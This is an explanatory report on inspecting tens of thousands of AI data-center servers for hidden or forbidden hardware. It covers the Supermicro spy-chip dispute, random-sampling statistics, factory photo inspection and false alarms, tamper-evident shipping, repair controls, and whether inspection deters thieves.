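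Even a chip's age can affect the measurements. In another test, two genuine boards whose main chips were made 12 weeks apart differed more from each other than a genuine board differed from one with a recycled chip. Zhu and colleagues suggest keeping separate reference measurements for each production batch.

If ten parts on a board each have two approved suppliers, the board has 1,024 correct versions, and keeping a reference picture of each can become unmanageable for a whole server. A camera can instead check each part separately against pictures of its approved alternatives, which takes only 20 pictures. An electrical measurement is harder to check this way because it combines the effects of many parts.

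A buyer should therefore require the supplier to announce every substitution before delivery, with the new part's name and data sheet. Somebody has to check that the new part has no radio, since some companies sell similar chips with and without one. An unannounced substitution is a good reason to set the server aside until the supplier explains it, though it isn't proof of tampering.

### The Supermicro dispute

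In October 2018, Bloomberg reported that Chinese spies had added a tiny chip to server motherboards made by Supermicro, a large American manufacturer. According to EnterpriseTech's *Supermicro* (2018), the story claimed that Amazon had found the chip in 2015 and that it was not much bigger than a grain of rice and not part of the boards' original design.

Supermicro, Amazon and Apple all denied the story. Graham Cluley's *Supermicro says independent investigation found no spy chips on its motherboards* recounts that the US Department of Homeland Security and the British intelligence agency GCHQ backed Amazon's and Apple's denials. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, called the story "100 percent a lie". Bloomberg said its reporters and editors had thoroughly vetted the story, and declined to comment when Business Insider (2018) asked about Supermicro's later test results.

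Supermicro hired an outside company to examine its boards. Menn (2018), in *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards*, identified the company as Nardello, citing a person familiar with the work. The investigators tested what Supermicro (2018) called a representative sample, including the type of board shown in the article, boards bought by the companies the article named, and newer boards. They found no malicious hardware.

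Bloomberg published further allegations in 2021. Supermicro (2021) rejected them too, and said no customer or government agency had ever told it of finding such a chip. The National Security Agency said it could not confirm the events Bloomberg described. Nobody has publicly shown one of the altered boards, so there is no good reason to treat the story as established.

But the tests could not disprove it either. Supermicro's letter does not say how many boards the investigators examined, and an attacker might have altered only a few boards for particular customers. The investigators also relied partly on functional tests, which check that a board works as it should. A spy would want an altered board to pass those tests. In *PCB Hardware Trojans*, McGuire, Ogras and Ozev (2019) found several kinds of board tampering that traditional methods can't detect.

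A server could plausibly contain hidden parts. UNSW's lecture notes *Week 7* describe counterfeit Cisco equipment with an added chip that bypassed a check for genuine hardware. Some Chinese-made solar inverters may also have contained wireless devices that the product documents did not mention, according to a May 2025 Reuters report cited by Weiss.

Although one altered board would have confirmed Bloomberg's claim about hidden chips in servers, inspectors could not refute it by finding clean boards, however many they checked, because it did not specify which boards to check. A buyer can avoid this problem for declared parts by naming the exact board and position. An inspector can then show with one photograph that, for example, the place for the buzzer on that board is empty.

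## How would the check work on tens of thousands of nodes?

An operator that buys 50,000 nodes can check all of them for the parts it asked the supplier to leave out, mostly by having the factory photograph every board. Taking servers apart to look for hidden parts is much slower, so it is practical only for a random sample. A sample of about 300 nodes is enough to catch a mistake that the supplier made on 1% of the 50,000, but it would almost certainly miss a single server that a spy had altered.

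### What a random sample can find

Suppose that a fraction p of the nodes are bad, meaning that they contain a part that should be absent. A node picked at random is good with probability 1 − p. If an inspector picks n nodes, they are all good with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of finding at least one bad node is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

MIRI uses this formula for inspections of AI data centers, on the condition that every check finds a flaw if there is one. For a 95% chance, the inspector needs

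n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

which is roughly 3 divided by p. If 1% of the nodes are bad, that means 299 inspections.

The formula allows the inspector to pick the same node twice. This hardly matters for a small sample, but it gives absurd results for a very large one. For a 95% chance of finding one bad node among 50,000, the formula requires about 150,000 inspections, three times the number of nodes. An inspector who never repeats a node has an n/50,000 chance of finding it in n inspections, and so needs 47,500.

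| Bad nodes out of 50,000 | Share | Inspections by the formula | Inspections without repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10% | 29 | 29 |
| 500 | 1% | 299 | 298 |
| 50 | 0.1% | 2,995 | About 2,900 |
| 5 | 0.01% | About 30,000 | About 22,500 |
| 1 | 0.002% | About 150,000 | 47,500 |

A supplier's mistakes tend to affect many nodes. If a placement machine has the wrong parts list, it fits a buzzer to every board until somebody notices, and a sample of 299 would very probably include one of those boards. A spy may need to tamper with only one server, and the same sample would have a 0.6% chance of including it.

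A clean sample also doesn't rule out hundreds of bad nodes. After 299 inspections without a problem, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the nodes are bad, but 1% of 50,000 is 500 nodes.

Inspectors also miss problems. If they recognize only half of the bad nodes they open, they need about 600 inspections instead of 299. If they can't recognize the problem at all, for example because the reference unit has the same hidden chip, no sample is large enough.

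Servers usually arrive in batches, and an operator may want to approve each batch before using it. If 1% of the nodes in a batch of 1,000 are bad, the operator would need to inspect 258 of them for a 95% chance of finding a bad one. Checking fifty such batches this way would take 12,900 inspections, compared with 299 if the order were sampled as a whole. Opening about six nodes from each batch would take much less work, but the evidence would build up slowly.

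If two people need four hours to take a node apart, inspect it and put it back together, a sample of 299 would take about 2,400 staff hours, a little more than one person's working year. Inspecting 47,500 nodes would take 380,000 hours, or 190 people for a year. At $100 an hour, that would cost $38 million, less than 0.2% of the price of 50,000 nodes at $460,000 each.

Staffing, breakage and security are therefore bigger obstacles than money to opening nearly every node. The operator would have to find and vet 190 skilled people, and they would break some of the hardware. Each of them would also spend hours at an open server with only one colleague present, which is the opportunity a spy would want.

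### Checking every board at the factory

A circuit board is easiest to inspect before workers attach the heat sinks and put it in a case. Many factories already photograph boards at that stage to find bad soldering. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (2025) describes the usual process, in which software checks each solder joint, good boards move on to the next step, and a worker examines suspect boards. The buyer can ask the factory to use the same process to check that certain positions on the board are empty.

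This is far better than sampling for finding a single bad board. Suppose the software flags 99% of misplaced parts, as the inspection company Cybord reports for its own product, and the worker confirms 90% of real problems, which is an assumption. The factory would then have an 89% chance of catching the board. An operator inspecting random nodes after delivery would have to take apart about 44,500 of them for the same chance.

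However, the pictures show only what is visible on that board at that moment, so they don't show a radio built into another chip or anything somebody adds later. They also don't cover power supplies, drives and network cards from other companies unless those companies photograph their boards too. The operator still needs to take apart a sample of servers, because that is the only check that covers the finished server.

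### Three hundred false alarms

Suppose that each node has 60 positions to check, such as the places for lights, buzzers and radio modules, and that the software raises one false alarm per 10,000 checks. The expected number of false alarms is

A = N × k × f

where N is the number of nodes, k is the number of positions per node, and f is the false-alarm rate. For 50,000 nodes there are three million checks and 300 false alarms. At 15 minutes each, they take 75 hours to resolve, which is easily affordable.

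The result depends heavily on the error rate. If Cybord's limit of 0.5% applied to each position, the software would raise up to 15,000 false alarms, and resolving that many would take 3,750 hours. A buyer should therefore measure the error rate at each position on a trial batch before agreeing to the process.

The factory can reduce alarms by making the software less sensitive, but it will then miss more real problems. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that a checker would detect every error if it rejected everything. Such a checker would be useless, so a detection rate means little without the corresponding false-alarm rate.

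Some factories are trying a second program that reviews the first one's alarms before a worker sees them. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) cites an experiment in which such a filter raised the F1 score, which penalizes both missed defects and false alarms, from 46% to 78%. But a filter that dismisses too many alarms also lets real defects through. Engineers call a bad board that gets through this way a slip, and consider it much worse than a false alarm. A security check with only 300 alarms doesn't need such a filter.

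Who resolves the alarms matters more. At the factory, this is normally a worker whose employer wants to ship the board and who has learned that most alarms are false. For the positions on the buyer's list, the buyer's own employee or an independent inspector should resolve the alarms, and should do so by looking at the board itself instead of the picture that caused the alarm. Factory staff can keep handling soldering defects.

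An attacker could hide among the false alarms in several ways. They could add a part at a position that often causes false alarms, where reviewers might only glance at it. Someone inside the factory could also cause hundreds of harmless alarms, for example by substituting parts without announcing it, so that reviewers start to rush. The simplest method may be to bribe a reviewer.

Counting alarms by position helps against the second method. If 300 false alarms are spread evenly over 60 positions, each position should have about five. Fifteen or more at one position would happen by chance only about once in 4,000 cases, so the buyer should ask for an explanation. But counting won't reveal one real alarm among five false ones at the same position, so someone has to resolve every alarm and a second person has to confirm the decision.

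The buyer can also test the reviewers by secretly adding boards with a forbidden part to the production line. The sampling formula gives a test size of 59 boards. If the process catches all of them, the buyer can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of boards with that kind of fault. Someone must then confirm that all 59 have been removed from the line.

### From the factory to the rack

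A photograph of a clean board is of little use if somebody can open the server on its way to the data center. The operator therefore needs a series of checks, each covering the period since the last one.

| Stage | Check | Nodes covered | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | Photograph both sides of every board | All | Parts inside chips, or added later |
| Transport | Put numbered seals on cases and boxes | All | Tampering before sealing, or a copied seal |
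| Arrival | Compare seals, serial numbers and component lists; switch on the lights | All | A hidden part with no digital identity |
| Before use | Take apart, X-ray and measure a random sample | About 300 | A few altered nodes |
| Repair | Photograph the new part and the open server | Every repaired node | An insider who controls both the repair and the pictures |

The operator should choose the sample only after the servers have arrived, because a supplier that knows in advance which nodes the inspectors will open can make sure those are clean.

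NIST recommends tamper-evident packaging and lists broken seals, inconsistent packaging and incorrect labels as warning signs that staff can spot before accepting a delivery. It also suggests tracking equipment by serial number or radio tag. A printed serial number is better for these servers because a radio tag would add another transmitter.

An ordinary numbered seal may be easy to copy. For equipment that inspectors install, MIRI describes embedding the electronics in clear resin full of reflective particles and recording where each particle lies. A seal made the same way would be very hard to reproduce. The factory would photograph the pattern, and data center staff would compare the seal with the photograph when the servers arrive. As MIRI notes, this reveals only tampering that happens after manufacture.

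NIST also suggests hiding the equipment's purpose, for example by buying through an intermediary. It advises against custom configurations because they can help an attacker identify the buyer's shipments, though it notes elsewhere in the same catalog that customization makes substituted parts easier to detect. Servers without lights are a custom configuration, so their buyer can't fully follow the advice against customization. The buyer can still avoid telling the shipping company who the servers are for and, as NIST also recommends, keep the time between order and delivery short.

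When a server arrives, its label should not count as proof of what is inside. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an American indictment accusing three men affiliated with Supermicro of conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. The alleged scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replica servers, with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of servers that had already gone to China.

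Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check that the equipment works, look for signs that somebody has moved the labels, and verify the identity of the people who show them around. An operator receiving its own servers can do the first two easily. If processors, GPUs or other chips have cryptographic identities, it can also check those against the factory's records. Avellar and Grunewald rate video inspections as less effective than visits because they are easier to stage, including with AI-generated video. A buyer should therefore send somebody to the factory rather than accept a video tour.

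If the arrival check takes 15 minutes per node, 50,000 nodes take 12,500 staff hours. Twenty people could finish in about 16 weeks, which is probably fast enough to keep up with deliveries. When staff open the boxes, they can also look for location trackers like those reported in Dell shipments.

### Repairs can undo the work

The factory's pictures become less useful every month because technicians keep replacing parts. If technicians make 500 hands-on repairs a month, they will make 24,000 across the 50,000 nodes in four years. If failures occur at random, 38% of the nodes will have had at least one repair by then.

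Even without an attack, standard spare parts can reintroduce components the buyer paid to remove. If one in 100 replacements is a standard part with a light or radio, 240 nodes will receive such a part over four years.

NIST has a control for this, SR-11(2), under which an organization keeps track of parts that are waiting for repair and of repaired parts that are waiting to go back into use. NIST's *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (2022), a guide that goes with its catalog of controls, adds that repair contracts should cover the authenticity of components. It also advises organizations to plan their purchases of spare parts. An operator could put these rules into practice as follows:

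1. Inspect every spare part when it arrives, photograph both sides of its board, and compare the pictures with those of an approved part.
2. Seal the approved parts and store them apart from parts that nobody has checked yet.
3. Record which spare goes into which node, and have two people present whenever the case is open.
4. Photograph the open server before closing it, and have somebody who did not do the repair compare the pictures with the reference unit.
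5. Seal the case again and record the new seal's number.
6. Treat any part that comes back from an outside repair shop as a new part, even if it has a familiar serial number.

Checking a loose part takes a few minutes because both sides are visible. At five minutes each, checking 500 parts a month would take about 42 hours. Thiergart and colleagues would already require two people for access to the protected areas, so the third step may not need extra staff.

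The photographs require a camera in a room that is supposed to have none. A fixed camera at the repair bench, without a radio or network connection, is safer than a technician's phone. Somebody should inspect that camera too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests a similar rule for treaty inspections, based on International Atomic Energy Agency practice. The owner of a data center could check a random sample of the inspectors' measuring devices for unauthorized functions.

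Technicians can also inspect nodes during repairs with little extra work. If every repair involved opening the case, they would see inside about 11% of the nodes in a year, far more than a sample of 299. The true share is lower because they can replace a power supply or fan from outside. Nodes that fail are not a random sample, so the operator should still choose some healthy ones at random. Opening 25 of those a month would give a 95% chance each year of finding at least one node that had regained a part, if 1% of the nodes had.

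### What the SL5 draft requires

The SL5 draft standard (Thiergart et al.) has two controls on inspection, and neither specifies how many units to inspect. SR-5(2) would require an organization to test the security features of a sample of its AI accelerators before accepting them. The tests check whether the server's main processors can read the accelerator's protected memory, whether the accelerator can prove its identity cryptographically, and whether it rejects firmware without a valid signature. An accelerator could pass all of these tests even if its server contained a working radio.

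SR-10 is closer to what a buyer of these servers needs. It calls for physical inspection of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterward, using methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. NIST's original control lets an organization inspect at random, at fixed intervals or when something suspicious happens, and Thiergart and colleagues do not choose among these. They also do not say whether "critical" hardware includes every node, or how many nodes would be an adequate sample.

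For details they refer to NIST's supply chain guide, which gives no sample size either. The guide tells organizations to identify their most critical components and inspect at least those. It also recommends putting inspection requirements into contracts with suppliers and, where relevant, their subcontractors. Such terms would give a buyer the right to photographs from the company that makes the power supplies. But the guide also allows an organization to accept commercial products on an approved list without verification, so an operator at this level should exclude its AI servers from that option in writing.

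An operator could fill in the gaps itself by requiring photographs of every board, a random sample of 299 nodes from the first order, and a new sample whenever production changes. To decide when a new sample is needed, it could use NIST's examples of reasons for an inspection, which include a change in packaging, specifications, factory location or the company that sells the part. If a supplier moves production to another factory, the old sample is no longer good evidence about the new servers.

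### Does random inspection deter a thief?

MIRI is optimistic about random inspection because the data center owner in its treaty scenario will cheat only if detection is unlikely, and loses if caught even once. The inspectors have an advantage that someone guarding a secret doesn't, because they can keep adding layers of defense and the owner has to get past all of them.

A simple calculation shows why a small sample can be enough. Suppose that an owner gains G by cheating successfully and loses L if caught, and that the chance of getting caught is d. Cheating stops being worthwhile when

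d > G / (G + L)

If the penalty for getting caught is nine times the gain, a 10% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. An owner who hid devices in 500 of 50,000 nodes would face that risk after inspections of 11 randomly chosen nodes. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies similar reasoning to audits of AI software. A client who checks ten of 1,000 blocks of records has about a 65% chance of noticing if somebody has tampered with 100 of them.

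The argument mostly fails for a hidden thief, because stealing a key may require tampering with only one machine, far fewer than an owner would need to train a secret model. With 299 inspections, the thief has a 0.6% chance of being caught, so to deter the thief, the loss from being caught would have to be about 166 times the gain from success. The actual loss is probably far smaller, because inspectors who find a device in a server may not be able to tell who put it there.

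A thief can also try again. Suppose a hidden device has to get past three independent checks, each of which finds it half the time. One attempt would succeed 12.5% of the time, but at least one of five would succeed 49% of the time. The owner in MIRI's scenario does not get five attempts. In practice, the thief's later attempts would be harder, since an operator who found one device would look much more carefully for others.

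Some of the argument still applies. A supplier is easy to identify and has contracts to lose, so random inspections give it a strong reason to follow the order and watch its own workers. Even an intelligence service loses something when a device is found, because the victim can warn others who may have the same one. MIRI also recommends that inspectors keep some of their abilities secret. An operator could likewise refuse to tell suppliers how many servers it opens or which tests it uses.

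Destroying servers to inspect them is hard to justify at this scale. MIRI assumes a price of $4 million per rack, so taking ten racks apart could cost up to $40 million. If 1% of racks were bad, a sample of ten would include a bad one only about 10% of the time. Raising that chance to 95% would take 299 racks and cost about $1.2 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes an AI auditing framework whose highest level includes destructive tests on hardware samples. The framework's creators say that level is not yet feasible. MIRI suggests destroying only cheap components that would make good hiding places. Destroying a few hundred management boards, for example, might be affordable.

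An operator can also make a thief's position more like that of the owner in MIRI's scenario by choosing at random, after delivery, which nodes will handle encryption keys. A spy at the factory then can't know which nodes to alter. If 200 of the 50,000 nodes handle keys, a single altered node has a 0.4% chance of being one of them. To have a 50% chance of altering at least one of the 200, the spy would have to alter about 173 nodes, and a random sample of 299 would then find at least one altered node about 65% of the time.

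The operator could also take all 200 nodes apart before giving them any keys, which would take about 1,600 staff hours. This works only if the keys stay on those nodes. If malware can copy a key to any other node in the cluster, a device hidden in one of the other 49,800 can still send it out.
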